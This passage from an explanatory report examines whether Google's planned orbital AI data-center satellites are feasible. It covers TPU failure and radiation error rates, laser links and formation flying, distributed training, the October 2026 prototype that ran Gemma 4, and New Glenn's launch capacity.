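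A satellite with one rack is close to that situation. It can't use chips in another rack unless its links to other satellites are fast enough. The effect of a failure also depends on the type of work. The 64 chips in an Ironwood rack form a 4 × 4 × 4 grid, and one missing chip can stop a job that needs the whole grid. But four chips together have 768 gigabytes of memory, enough for a large AI model. A satellite that runs a separate copy of a model on each group of four would lose only one-sixteenth of its capacity when a group fails.

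The next table shows the effect of this over five years, the mission length in Google's paper. In it, each group of four chips and its host computer fails as one unit. The failure rates are illustrative because TPUs have no long record in orbit, and radiation could make the actual rates higher.

| Units that fail each year | Capacity left after five years | Average capacity over five years | Units to launch so that 16 still work at the end |
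|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 98% | 17 |
| 3% | 86% | 93% | 19 |
| 5% | 77% | 88% | 21 |
| 10% | 59% | 78% | 28 |

The last column gives averages, so some satellites would end up with fewer than 16. Spares are tolerable at failure rates of a few percent. They add mass and cost, but the operator can leave them off until needed, so they don't require a larger array or radiator.

Aging solar panels also reduce capacity, but this loss overlaps with the loss from failed chips, which need no electricity. If 14% of the chips have failed and the array has lost 15% of its power, the satellite still has about 85% of its original capacity. Google could therefore plan for the chips and the array to decline together, and launch fewer spare chips and a smaller array than it would need to keep full capacity for five years.

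A cooling failure could do more damage than the failure of any single chip. If the satellite has one pumped loop, a leak or a broken pump could stop the whole computer. Two independent loops would let it keep running at reduced power. If the satellite uses many separate heat pipes instead, a puncture would disable only one, which is another reason to prefer passive cooling.

Chips in orbit will fall behind newer ones even if they never fail. From 2017 to 2025, the peak performance per watt of Google's training TPUs rose about 30-fold, according to Jouppi and colleagues. About half of that factor came from a switch to less precise arithmetic. At the same average pace, new chips on the ground would do five to eight times as much work per watt as a satellite's chips by the end of a five-year mission. Five years in orbit still isn't unreasonably long, since Jouppi and colleagues assume that TPUs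 on the ground stay in use for six.

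## Can separate satellites work together as one computer?

Satellites could share large AI jobs if the laser links between them were about a hundred times faster than today's. In a 2025 paper, Google proposed reaching that speed by flying the satellites a few hundred meters apart. So far the company has reported only a bench test of such a link. It does not appear to have announced that it will link the 2029 satellites or fly them in close formation, and Reuters mentions neither in its report on the launch booking.

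Without links, each satellite can still run any job that fits on its own rack, which covers a good deal of AI use. A handful of linked satellites would be a small computer by Google's standards. Five satellites with 64 chips each would have 320 chips, while an Ironwood pod on the ground has 9,216.

### Which jobs need more than one rack?

A large language model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. When several chips share a model, each does part of the arithmetic and needs results from the others before it can continue. If the connection between them is slow, the chips sit idle while they wait for those results.

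Running a trained model often takes only a few chips. An Ironwood rack has about 12 terabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. Van Berkel therefore thinks each satellite could answer its own stream of requests without flying in formation. A busy service would need several copies of the model, but the copies wouldn't have to communicate.

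Training is much harder to divide. In the most common method, data parallelism, each rack holds a copy of the model, processes a different batch of text, and computes how every parameter should change. All the racks then average their results before starting the next step. Other methods split a single layer's arithmetic among chips, or give different layers to different chips. These chips must exchange data so often that operators usually keep them within a rack or a small group of racks.

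With one rack per satellite, any job larger than a rack has to use the links between satellites. On the ground, a rack holds a 4 × 4 × 4 grid of Ironwood chips, and the 16 chips on each face connect to the next rack. At Google's published interconnect speed, those 16 connections together carry about 12.8 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues set a similar target for the satellites, on the order of 10 Tbps per link.

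### How would the laser links work?

Optical inter-satellite links use lasers to carry data between satellites. Commercial links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), typically over thousands of kilometers. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, for example, exchange about 100 Gbps over distances of up to 5,400 km.

These links are slow mainly because a laser beam spreads out. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate the power that reaches a distant receiver with a standard formula:

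P_R = P_T × G_T × G_R × (λ/4πd)² × L

- P_R is the power received and P_T the power sent, here 5 watts.
- G_T and G_R measure how tightly the two telescopes focus the light. For telescopes 10 cm wide, each is about 32 billion.
- λ is the wavelength, 1.55 micrometers.
- d is the distance between the satellites.
- L is the fraction of the light left after other losses, about one half.

At 5,000 km, the beam is at least 190 meters wide and the receiver collects at most 1.6 microwatts. A fast data-center transceiver, which sends and receives the light, needs about 10 microwatts. The power received is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples it.

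With enough power, the satellites could send many colors of laser light at once, each as a separate channel, as optical fibers on the ground do. Google's design has 24 channels of 400 Gbps each, or 9.6 Tbps in total. Packing the colors more tightly could raise this to 12.8 Tbps.

The team estimates that all 24 channels would work at up to about 300 km, so the satellites don't need to fly within a few hundred meters of each other just to receive enough power. Flying closer together does let them use several narrower beams side by side. A laser beam of radius a stays narrow only over a distance of about πa²/λ, where λ is the wavelength, so a beam with a 5 cm radius can cover 5 km and one with half that radius can cover 1.25 km. Four of the smaller beams fit in the space of the larger one, and each can carry its own 24 channels.

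| Distance | What limits the link | Capacity in the ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 1.6 microwatts received | About 100 Gbps with existing equipment |
| 1,000 km | 40 microwatts received, enough for 4 channels | 1.6 Tbps |
| 300 km | 24 channels in one beam | 9.6 Tbps |
| 1.25 km | 4 beams side by side | 38 Tbps |
| 0.32 km | 16 beams side by side | 154 Tbps |

In a bench test, Google used off-the-shelf parts to send 800 Gbps each way across a short path through open air, with a single pair of transceivers, according to Beals. That is eight times the speed of a Starlink link but one-twelfth of the 9.6 Tbps design. The result supports the claim that data-center equipment can work without a fiber, but Google did not test 24 channels together, parallel beams, or equipment exposed to launch vibration and radiation.

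It also did not test pointing between moving satellites. For a 5 km link, the paper calls for an accuracy of about one microradian, which is a sideways error of 5 mm. Commercial terminals already point this accurately over thousands of kilometers, but doing so with several beams at once, on a satellite with large, flexible solar panels and perhaps a coolant pump, may be harder. Google plans to try optical links on the two prototypes due in 2027. Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, expects them to test formation flying as well, according to isstracker.pl's *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*.

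### How would 81 satellites stay together?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues illustrate their plan with a cluster of 81 satellites, 1 km in radius, at an average altitude of 650 km. Neighboring satellites are about 100 to 200 meters apart. If each carried one 64-chip rack, the cluster would have 5,184 chips, a little over half as many as an Ironwood pod.

The satellites move relative to one another as they orbit. Suppose one satellite follows a circular orbit and its neighbor a slightly oval orbit of the same average size. Both take the same time to go around the Earth. When the neighbor is higher, it moves more slowly and drops back, and when it is lower, it speeds up and moves ahead. Seen from the first satellite, the neighbor traces an ellipse once per orbit, twice as long in the direction of flight as it is high.

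Every satellite in the cluster moves this way around the center. The group fits in an ellipse that extends 1 km ahead of and behind the center and 0.5 km above and below it. If the Earth were a perfect sphere and no other forces acted, the pattern would repeat forever without fuel.

The satellites' orbits must be almost exactly the same size. If one satellite's orbit is a meter too large and isn't corrected, the satellite falls behind by about 9 meters per lap, or 140 meters a day, which is roughly the distance to its neighbor. The cluster therefore needs precise measurement and frequent small corrections, partly to avoid collisions.

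The Earth's equatorial bulge also distorts the pattern slightly. The researchers compensate by changing the ellipse's proportions from 2:1 to 2:1.0037. They calculate that thrusters would then have to cancel a remaining drift of less than 3 meters per second per year for each kilometer from the center. Over five years, a satellite at the edge would need a total speed change of at most 15 meters per second, which takes about 5 kg of propellant for a five-ton satellite with a typical electric thruster.

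That estimate comes from a simulation that included only the Earth's gravity and the effect of its bulge. It left out air drag, the pressure of sunlight, the pull of the Sun and Moon, and smaller irregularities in the Earth's gravity. Most of these forces push neighboring satellites almost equally, so they move the whole cluster without pulling it apart. The researchers say drag might be the exception, because it can differ between satellites. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the solar panels fly nearly edge-on to the thin air. If a satellite with 370 square meters of panels tilts them by 5°, it exposes an extra 32 square meters to the air and slows down more than its neighbors.

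The real fuel requirement will therefore be higher than in the simulation, but it could still be small. Germany's two TanDEM-X radar satellites flew a few hundred meters apart for years. Google's cluster would have 81 satellites, however, and its team acknowledges that no constellation that large has flown this close together.

The lasers also have to track the satellites' relative motion while staying accurate to a few microradians. As a neighboring satellite moves around its ellipse, its direction swings by up to about 20° to either side of the average, at up to 1,000 microradians per second. The motion is smooth and predictable, which should make tracking easier.

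### Could a cluster train a large model?

Van Berkel's pessimism about training comes from a comparison of a one-gigawatt data center on the ground with 8,000 linked satellites. The example is a model with a trillion parameters that processes about a million tokens of text per step. In each step, about 12 terabytes have to cross from one half of the network to the other. By van Berkel's figures, the arithmetic takes about 3 milliseconds and the transfer takes 0.4 milliseconds on the ground. In orbit the transfer takes much longer:

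| Arrangement of 8,000 satellites | Transfer time with 100 Gbps links | Transfer time with 10 Tbps links |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grid | 5.3 seconds | 53 milliseconds |
| Cube | 1.2 seconds | 12 milliseconds |

With today's satellite links, the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time. Even with links as fast as those in Google's design, they would still be idle most of the time.

The assumed batch of a million tokens is very small, though, at only 125 tokens for each of the 8,000 racks. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. With a batch of that size, the arithmetic would take about 48 milliseconds, and the cube with 10 Tbps links would spend more time computing than communicating.

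With 81 satellites in a nine-by-nine grid and 16 million tokens per step, the same method gives just under five seconds for the arithmetic and about one second for the transfer at 9.6 Tbps. At 100 Gbps, the transfer would take nearly two minutes. These estimates are optimistic because common averaging methods send data across a grid more than once and each relay adds delay. Still, they suggest that training within one cluster is plausible if Google can build the links. Spreading a job over thousands of satellites is much more doubtful.

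Operators could also have the racks communicate less often. Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to averaging across all the racks, but operators may not have to do it at every step. DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, lets groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. In the original experiments, it cut communication about 500-fold with little or no loss of quality, though the models had at most 400 million parameters. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) proposes a related approach, in which satellites train on their own data and exchange only compact updates.

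### How far apart can satellites be when they run a model?

Even to run a trained model, data centers often split the work among racks to use the chips more efficiently. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) calculates how two such methods would work with one rack per satellite.

One method splits the work of answering a prompt between two satellites. The first processes the prompt and sends its stored results to the second, which generates the text. For a 32,000-token prompt to Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, the results take up 12.6 gigabytes. Sending them takes about one second at 100 Gbps and an eighth of a second at 800 Gbps. Moving the satellites from 300 meters to 1,000 km apart adds only 3.3 milliseconds, so the link's capacity affects the delay far more than its length does.

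The other method splits each of the model's layers between two satellites. One handles attention, the part that relates tokens to one another, and the other handles the rest. Data has to make a round trip between them at every layer for every token. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so at 100 km the travel time alone adds 63 milliseconds per token and limits each user to about 16 tokens per second. More bandwidth can't shorten this delay, because the signal already travels at the speed of light. The satellites have to be within about 1 to 3 km of each other to reach 100 tokens per second while spending only a tenth of the time on communication.

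Troch and colleagues therefore propose compact clusters for the frequent exchanges, with longer links between clusters for the stored results. They assume 800 Gbps at every distance but warn that this rate may be unrealistic over long paths. Google's ideal link budget would allow that rate at 1,000 km, but without much margin. At a few hundred meters, radio might be an alternative that is easier to point. A ground test has reached 221 Gbps by radio over 500 meters.

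### Who decides which satellite does what?

A data center's scheduling software treats chips of the same type as interchangeable. Li and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in orbit, where identical satellites can differ in temperature, battery charge and contact with the ground. The problem should be milder in a compact cluster like Google's. Its 81 satellites would enter the Earth's shadow within about a third of a second of one another and pass over the same ground stations together, though they would still differ in wear and failed parts.

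*Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that some satellites in each cluster act as gateways. They receive requests through a separate network of low-orbit satellites and divide the work among the computing satellites. This could also solve the problem of short contacts with the ground, but it requires a second constellation.

Satellites can deliver results sooner by sharing work, even without faster chips. In *StarMind*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied satellites that process radar images. Dividing the work over laser links delivered the result in 41 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for localized onboard processing and 146 minutes for processing on the ground. The advantage is greatest when the raw data is large and the result is small.

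### Would one large structure be better?

A single structure could connect its racks with ordinary optical fiber, so it would not need to aim lasers between them or burn fuel to keep them in formation. The racks could also share power and cooling. Starcloud's white paper describes a five-gigawatt version with solar and cooling panels about 4 km on a side. Using fiber would not reduce delay, because light travels about a third more slowly in fiber than in a vacuum.

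The Google team's objections, including assembly in space and the extra structural mass, apply most strongly to a structure that size. A cluster also lets the operator replace one satellite at a time and add newer chips as they appear. But every satellite needs its own thrusters, radios and control system, and the cluster depends on laser links that nobody has yet used in space at the planned speed.

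The integrated sheet that Gaalema and colleagues propose is a middle option because it would need no assembly in space. But its internal connections are too slow for training, so a single structure does not guarantee a fast network.

At the scale of the 2029 flight, Google could probably have put two or more racks on one satellite and connected them with cables. It chose several satellites with about one rack each, which fits the cluster plan. That choice would also make sense if the satellites work alone, since a failure on one would leave the others running.

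## What have radiation tests and the first satellite shown?

Google's chips will probably survive five years of radiation in orbit, but they will make some undetected errors. In a particle beam, one TPU absorbed 20 times the dose Google expects over a five-year mission without failing permanently. Undetected errors were rare enough for answering queries but may be too frequent for training. Google's first satellite, in orbit since October 2026, has run an AI model on one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes per run. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have published any heat or radiation measurements from it.

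### How radiation harms a chip

A satellite at 650 km encounters fast protons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from beyond the solar system. As these particles pass through a chip, they free electric charge, and some of it gets stuck in the chip's insulating layers. Over the years, this trapped charge makes transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure the radiation a chip absorbs over its life, called its total ionizing dose, in rad (one rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram).

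A single particle can also cause an error immediately. The charge along its track may flip a stored bit or send a false pulse through the circuits that do arithmetic. The chip usually works normally a moment later, but one of its numbers is wrong. An error that no check reports is called silent data corruption. In an AI chip, a fault in a shared part such as the scheduler can spread to many of the units that do the calculations, as *Safe-NEureka* (2026) points out.

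Satellite builders traditionally use radiation-hardened chips. Van Berkel rules these out for affordable AI computing because they are slower, more expensive and several manufacturing generations behind. Google therefore has to show that an ordinary data-center chip is good enough.

### What Google did in the proton beam

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a Trillium TPU and its host server to the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, at the University of California, Davis. The cyclotron's beam of 67 million electronvolt (MeV) protons was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the whole chip package, including its high-bandwidth memory.

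The team kept the heat sinks on so that the chip could run at full power. Because the main heat sink would have blocked the beam, they irradiated the chip from below, through the chassis, a smaller heat sink and the circuit board. The protons lost energy on the way and reached the silicon with a range of energies below 67 MeV.

The chip ran three kinds of software in the beam. One wrote patterns to the high-bandwidth memory and read them back, another mainly did arithmetic, and the third ran a complete transformer, the type of AI model behind chatbots. The memory tests logged errors and continued, while the other two stopped at the first significant error, which showed the radiation dose needed to cause one.

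The researchers used standard space-radiation software to estimate that the chip would receive about 150 rad a year in orbit, or 750 rad over five years. At its weakest, the test beam delivered about 2 rad a minute, equal to nearly five days of radiation in orbit. At full strength, it could deliver the five-year dose in 45 seconds.

The memory was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose, showing irregularities from 2,000 rad, which a satellite would take about 13 years to absorb. In the other tests, the chip kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tried, and the team attributed no permanent failure to dose up to that level. Only one chip was tested to 15,000 rad, so we can't tell much about how chips differ, but a 20-fold margin leaves plenty of room for variation.

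The estimate of 150 rad assumes shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, which weighs 27 kg per square meter. A box of that thickness around a standard rack would weigh about 250 kg. The satellite's structure and other equipment would provide some of this shielding, so the extra mass could be much smaller.

### How many errors would a rack make?

Accumulated dose looks like a minor problem. Single-particle errors are more serious, and the beam test gives a way to estimate them. The transformer and arithmetic tests produced one silent corruption for every 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the workload, or about one per 17 rad for a typical transformer:

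150 rad a year ÷ 17 rad per error = about 8.8 errors a year for each chip

8.8 × 64 chips = about 565 errors a year

A 64-chip rack would therefore make a silent error about every 15 hours. The range of workloads gives 480 to 670 errors a year.

The same method works for the other faults the team measured. The table assumes one host computer per four chips, as in an Ironwood rack.

| Fault | Dose per fault in the beam | Per year, one chip or host | Per year, 64 chips and 16 hosts |
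|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 17 rad | 8.8 | 565 |
| Memory error detected but not corrected | 44 rad | 3.4 | 218 |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | 2 |
| Host crash or reboot | 450 rad for the processor, 400 for its memory | 0.7 | 11 |

Error-correcting code kept the memory errors from going undetected. It stores a few extra bits with each block of data, which typically let the memory repair one flipped bit and detect two. The code works less well when one particle flips several neighboring bits. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) warns that such clusters are a particular risk for stacked memory, where AI chips keep their models. Google couldn't measure how many errors the code repaired, because the memory's firmware reports them only above a threshold set by its manufacturer.

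Most of the silent errors came from the processor's logic and its small on-chip memory. Van Berkel thinks error-correcting codes, or detection and recovery, can handle single-particle errors. Codes in the large memory stacks would not be enough for Google's chip, because many errors occur during calculation.

These rates may not apply to the 2029 satellites. An Ironwood chip has six times as much high-bandwidth memory as a Trillium chip. If the error rate per gigabyte were the same, a rack of 64 Ironwood chips would have about 1,300 uncorrectable memory errors a year instead of 218. Chips also used to become less sensitive to single particles as manufacturers shrank their circuits, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that this trend does not continue beyond the 5-nanometer generation. Google would need to beam-test whichever chip it chooses.

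### Why training is harder to protect than answering queries

The effect of an error depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that TPUs commonly use, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, which would hardly affect an AI model's output. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's size, changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An error that large could ruin the whole calculation, but it would be easy to detect.

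Google's researchers consider the error rate "likely acceptable" for queries. If a chip answers one query a second, as they assume, radiation would affect about one answer in three million. The risk would be about one in 90,000 for a long answer that occupies four chips for ten seconds, but chips normally serve many users at once and an error might affect only one of them. Language models make other mistakes far more often. A radiation error also usually doesn't affect the next query, which starts a new calculation from the stored model.

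Each training step starts from the model produced by the previous step, so an error carries forward. Averaging also spreads one rack's wrong number to all the others. Many small errors would probably do no harm because training already involves a lot of random variation. A large one could spoil the model, and if nobody noticed for days, the operator would have to go back to an earlier copy and repeat the work.

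The risk also increases with the number of chips. At the beam-test rates, Google's example cluster of 81 satellites, with 64 chips on each, would have a silent error about every 11 minutes and an uncorrectable memory error every half hour. Each memory error could stop the job until the software restarted it from a saved copy. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors on the ground. Per chip, the satellites' memory errors alone would be about 20 times as frequent as Meta's interruptions.

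This does not make training impossible. Li and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including saving copies frequently, checking outputs and repeating critical calculations. Running everything twice would catch most errors but halve the satellite's useful capacity. Most of an AI model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, which checksums can check with much less extra computation. The chip adds a row of column totals to the first grid. After the multiplication, the last row of the result should equal the totals of the columns above it. For a grid with 1,000 rows, this adds about 0.1% to the multiplication, plus the work of adding up the totals. Rounding makes the smallest errors hard to spot, but they affect the result least.

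Google's researchers call for more study of how radiation affects training and how well such protections work. Their own test could not answer these questions because the transformer run stopped at its first significant error. A better experiment would inject errors at the expected rate into a full training run and compare the finished model with one trained normally. Google could do that on the ground without a particle beam.

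### What protons alone cannot test

Protons cause much of the damage in low orbit, so a proton beam was a sensible choice for Google's test. But cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei, up to iron and beyond. A proton usually has to hit a nucleus in the chip to flip a bit, and the fragments from that collision release the charge that flips it. An iron nucleus deposits nearly 700 times as much energy along its path as a proton of the same speed, so it can flip a bit without such a collision.

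The most worrying possibility is latch-up, in which a particle lets a large current flow between parts of the chip. Li and colleagues list it among the faults that can be destructive. A power supply that cuts off quickly can often save the chip. Google's beam test can't rule out latch-up from heavy nuclei, and Google's finding of no permanent failures is about accumulated radiation dose.

Heavy nuclei also make the error rates above less certain. The estimate assumes that a rad in orbit causes as many errors as a rad in the beam. Cosmic rays add little to the dose, but each heavy nucleus is much more likely to cause an error, so the true rate could be higher. Part of the dose in orbit comes from electrons, which rarely flip bits, so the true rate could also be lower.

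It is difficult to test how heavy nuclei affect a complete computer. At many accelerators, heavy ions penetrate only a fraction of a millimeter into silicon, so engineers have to thin the chip and remove its heat sink, or book time at one of the few laboratories with more energetic beams.

The errors would also be unevenly spaced. A satellite receives much of its proton dose over the South Atlantic, where the radiation belt comes closest to Earth, and solar storms can send bursts of particles toward the poles. Hubble Space Telescope operators switch off some instruments over the South Atlantic. Google could likewise pause training there and run work that tolerates errors.

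### The satellite that wrote a haiku

Google built its first test satellite, which is about the size of a refrigerator, with Planet. Engineers shook it along all three axes to imitate a launch, because individual components can experience 50 to 100 times the force of gravity on the way up (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). They also tested it in a vacuum chamber that reproduces the temperatures of space, according to NPR.

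The satellite launched on 1 October 2026 from Vandenberg, California, on SpaceX's Transporter-18 mission. By 10 October it was operating as expected, according to Google (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). Checks of its systems took about three weeks. In the last week of October, the team sent the first prompt to Gemma 4, an openly available Google model loaded onto it before launch.

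The Suncatcher team asked for a haiku about being in space. They sent the prompt as the satellite passed over a ground station, and the reply, which began "Blue marble below", came down over Svalbard in Norway, according to *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026). The team then asked for limericks and for reports on the satellite's own systems. In *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, Beals (2026) announced the result on 30 October as the first AI response from a "data center class TPU in orbit".

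Google was the first to get an answer from a TPU in orbit, but other data-center chips had already run AI there. Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a data-center graphics processor, in November 2025 and used it to run a Google model, NPR reports. According to *Space-CIM*, an H100 in space has also trained nanoGPT, a small language model.

Reports differ on what limits each run. On launch day, NPR reported that heat limits runs to 15 minutes. TechCrunch later attributed the limit to power, reporting that the satellite generates up to one kilowatt and can turn on only one of its four TPUs, for about 20 minutes at a time (quoted in Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry*, 2026).

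The TechCrunch account is probably the better guide to how the satellite works now, since it appeared after the first run. Limited power also explains why only one chip runs at a time. If each chip needs close to the kilowatt estimated for each chip in an Ironwood rack, running all four would take several times the power the panels produce. According to Stanciuc, Omar Sanseviero, who works on Gemma, wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy, which suggests that the satellite draws on a battery during each run. Heat may still limit a run to a similar length.

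### What a year in orbit can measure

Google plans to operate the satellite for about a year and is now testing how the chips cope with heat and radiation. The short runs limit how much it can learn about silent errors. One 20-minute run on every orbit would give about five hours of computing a day, or a fifth of a year over the full year. At the rate from the beam test, Google should expect about two silent errors. Even if that rate is exactly right, Google has about a one-in-six chance of seeing none. With one run a day, the expected number of errors falls to about 0.1.

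The flight can therefore reveal an error rate many times higher than predicted, but it can't confirm the prediction precisely. It is also a weak test of accumulated dose, because at 150 rad a year the chips would absorb less than a tenth of the dose at which Trillium's memory began to show irregularities. The satellite is more useful for finding problems that a beam can't reproduce, such as damage from launch or from repeated heating and cooling, and faults caused by heavy nuclei while a chip is on.

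Beals told NPR that the flight was "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space. The distance from there to one of the 2029 satellites is large, as this comparison with an illustrative 64-chip rack shows:

| | October 2026 prototype | 64-chip rack in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running at once | 1 of 4 | 64 |
| Length of a run | About 20 minutes | Nearly continuous |
| Power | Up to 1 kW | Roughly 35 to 100 kW |
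| Computing per day | At most about 5 chip-hours, with one run per orbit | About 1,500 chip-hours |

The rack would do at least 300 times as much computing a day, even if its chips were no faster. Running continuously also tests the cooling system differently. In a short run, the metal around the chip can absorb much of the heat and release it afterward, but a rack that never stops has no pause in which to release stored heat.

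### The two satellites planned for 2027

Google's next step is a pair of satellites that will generate more power and test laser links between them. TechCrunch reported that the pair will follow if the chips on the first satellite prove capable.

The original plan, as Beals described it in November 2025, was a single mission with two satellites, due by early 2027, that would test the TPUs and laser links together. In April 2026, Fortune still reported two pilot satellites for early 2027. Google has instead flown one satellite to test the chips first and left the laser links for the later pair to test, so the program now has three satellites. Recent reports say only that the pair is due in 2027.

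Google does not appear to have explained the change, but it makes engineering sense. Google could launch a single satellite without waiting for the laser equipment, and a basic fault in the chips or their cooling would show up before it launched the more complicated pair. But the first satellite is due to keep working until about October 2027, so Google may have to finish the pair before it has a full year of results.

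If the pair launches late in 2027, Google will have little more than a year to use the results before the New Glenn flight in the first quarter of 2029. Satellite builders have usually settled the main design by that stage, so the results might come in time to change the software and operating plans but too late to change the radiators or the power system.

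## Can New Glenn fly the mission in early 2029?

New Glenn can probably lift several rack-scale satellites, and it should be flying regularly again by 2029. But Google's launch, planned for the first quarter of that year, looks more likely than not to be delayed. The rocket has flown three times and failed to deliver its customer's satellite on the third flight. In May 2026, the next rocket exploded during a test and wrecked the only pad from which Blue Origin can launch New Glenn.

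### The rocket and its larger version

New Glenn has two stages and stands about 98 meters tall. The first stage, or booster, has seven BE-4 engines, which burn liquefied natural gas with liquid oxygen. Each produces 640,000 pounds of thrust, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). The booster separates about three minutes after liftoff and lands on a ship roughly 1,000 km out to sea. Blue Origin designs each booster for at least 25 flights. Two hydrogen-burning BE-3U engines carry the second stage and the satellites to orbit. The second stage flies only once, so every launch needs a new one.

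In November 2025 Blue Origin announced a larger version of New Glenn, the 9x4, named for its nine first-stage and four second-stage engines. The current version, with seven and two, is the 7x2. Blue Origin intends to keep both in service, flying them from two neighboring pads at Launch Complex 36 (LC-36) in Cape Canaveral, Florida.

| | 7x2 | 9x4 |
|---|---|---|
| Payload to low Earth orbit | 45 tons | Over 70 tons |
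| Width of the fairing | 7 meters | 8.7 meters |
| Florida pad | LC-36A, under repair | LC-36B, under construction |
| Flights so far | 3 | None |

Neither company appears to have said which version Google will use. The 7x2 is the safer guess, since it has flown and is probably large enough. A source quoted in *Blue Origin revealed some massively cool plans for its New Glenn rocket* thought the 9x4 could fly as early as 2027, but that was before the explosion.

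### How much can it carry toward the poles?

Blue Origin does not seem to have published a figure for New Glenn's payload to sun-synchronous orbit, and that field is blank in Space Launch Now, a launch database. A rough estimate is possible if the 45 tons refers to a low orbit reached by flying east.

Without the boost from the Earth's rotation, and heading slightly west, the rocket needs about 0.5 km per second of extra speed. Climbing to 650 km, the altitude in Google's 2025 paper, instead of about 200 km takes another 0.25 km per second. The rocket equation turns this into payload:

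speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at ignition ÷ mass at burnout)

A hydrogen engine's exhaust leaves at about 4.4 km per second. This estimate assumes that the second stage weighs 25 tons empty and burns 175 tons of propellant. With a 45-ton payload, the stage gains 4.4 × ln(245 ÷ 70), or 5.5 km per second. To gain 6.25 km per second, it can carry only about 30 tons.

All three New Glenn flights left from Cape Canaveral, where rockets normally fly east over the Atlantic. To reach a near-polar orbit from there, a rocket has to go south past Florida's coastal cities and then over Cuba. A SpaceX Falcon 9 did this in 2020, in the first polar launch from Florida in decades. But the rocket has to head farther out to sea before turning, which uses propellant.

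Recovering New Glenn's booster adds a complication, because a point 1,000 km due south of the pad is in the Caribbean, near the Cayman Islands. Blue Origin would have to send its landing ship there, or save enough propellant to land the booster closer to Florida and accept a smaller payload.

Vandenberg Space Force Base in California is a more natural launch site because rockets can fly south from there over open ocean. Google's October 2026 prototype launched from Vandenberg. In April 2026, the U.S. Space Force chose Blue Origin for final talks on leasing Space Launch Complex 14, which would be the company's first launch site in California, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin one step closer to launching New Glenn from Vandenberg*.

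Blue Origin has no launch pad at Vandenberg yet. isstracker.pl's *Blue Origin moves toward launch at Vandenberg* describes the site as undeveloped, and Behind the Black, a space news blog, quotes the Space Force as requiring safety assessments and an environmental impact analysis before any construction. Blue Origin took over LC-36 in Florida in 2015 and first launched from it in 2025, although much of that wait was for the rocket. Finishing a new heavy-lift pad at Vandenberg by early 2029 would be fast. Neither Google nor Blue Origin appears to have named a launch site for the mission, but Florida is more likely.

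### How many satellites would fit?

The table below is based on a payload of 25 tons, five less than the 30-ton estimate, to allow for the detour from Florida and the structure that holds and releases the satellites. The fairing has roughly 450 cubic meters of usable space, but only half is assumed to be available because boxy satellites don't fill a round fairing and they need clearance.

It uses Turyshev's satellite design, scaled to two power levels. The 100-kilowatt version is the example from the cooling section, and 35 kilowatts is the low estimate for a rack's worth of newer TPUs. The folded solar panels are 3 cm thick, the folded radiators are 5 cm thick, and the body with the computer takes up 12 cubic meters. These figures are illustrative.

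| Power of each satellite | Mass of each | How many fit by mass | Folded volume of each | How many fit by volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 3.4 to 5.9 tons | 4 to 7 | 41 cubic meters | 5 |
| 35 kW | 1.2 to 2.1 tons | 11 to 20 | 22 cubic meters | 10 |

So a 7x2 could carry four or five of the larger satellites, or about ten of the smaller ones. Google's "several" fits the larger ones well, but it could also describe smaller satellites on a partly empty rocket, which is a reasonable way to fly an experiment. On the same assumptions, a 9x4 could carry six to eight of the larger satellites, but the mission doesn't seem to need it.

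The smaller satellites' masses are the least reliable numbers here. The table probably understates them, because thrusters, radios and control computers don't shrink in proportion to a satellite's power. But volume limits how many satellites fit on the rocket more than mass does, so the extra mass wouldn't change that number much.

### The three flights

| Date | Payload | Booster |
|---|---|---|
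| 16 January 2025 | Blue Ring Pathfinder, a Blue Origin test payload, reached its planned orbit | Lost during descent |
| 13 November 2025 | NASA's two ESCAPADE probes left for Mars | Landed on a ship |
| 19 April 2026 | BlueBird 7, an AST SpaceMobile satellite, went into too low an orbit and was a total loss | Landed again, on its second flight |

New Glenn reached orbit on its first attempt, an achievement for a rocket this size (Rosenberg, *Blue Origin launches New Glenn rocket into orbit on first attempt*). The booster was lost on that flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, had Blue Origin investigate. The company found that the booster's engines had not restarted for the descent. Ten months after the first launch, Blue Origin landed its second booster. Only SpaceX had previously landed a booster from an orbital rocket (CSIS, *How Important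 Is Blue Origin’s Second New Glenn Launch?*, 2025). Blue Origin then refurbished the booster and flew it again in April 2026.

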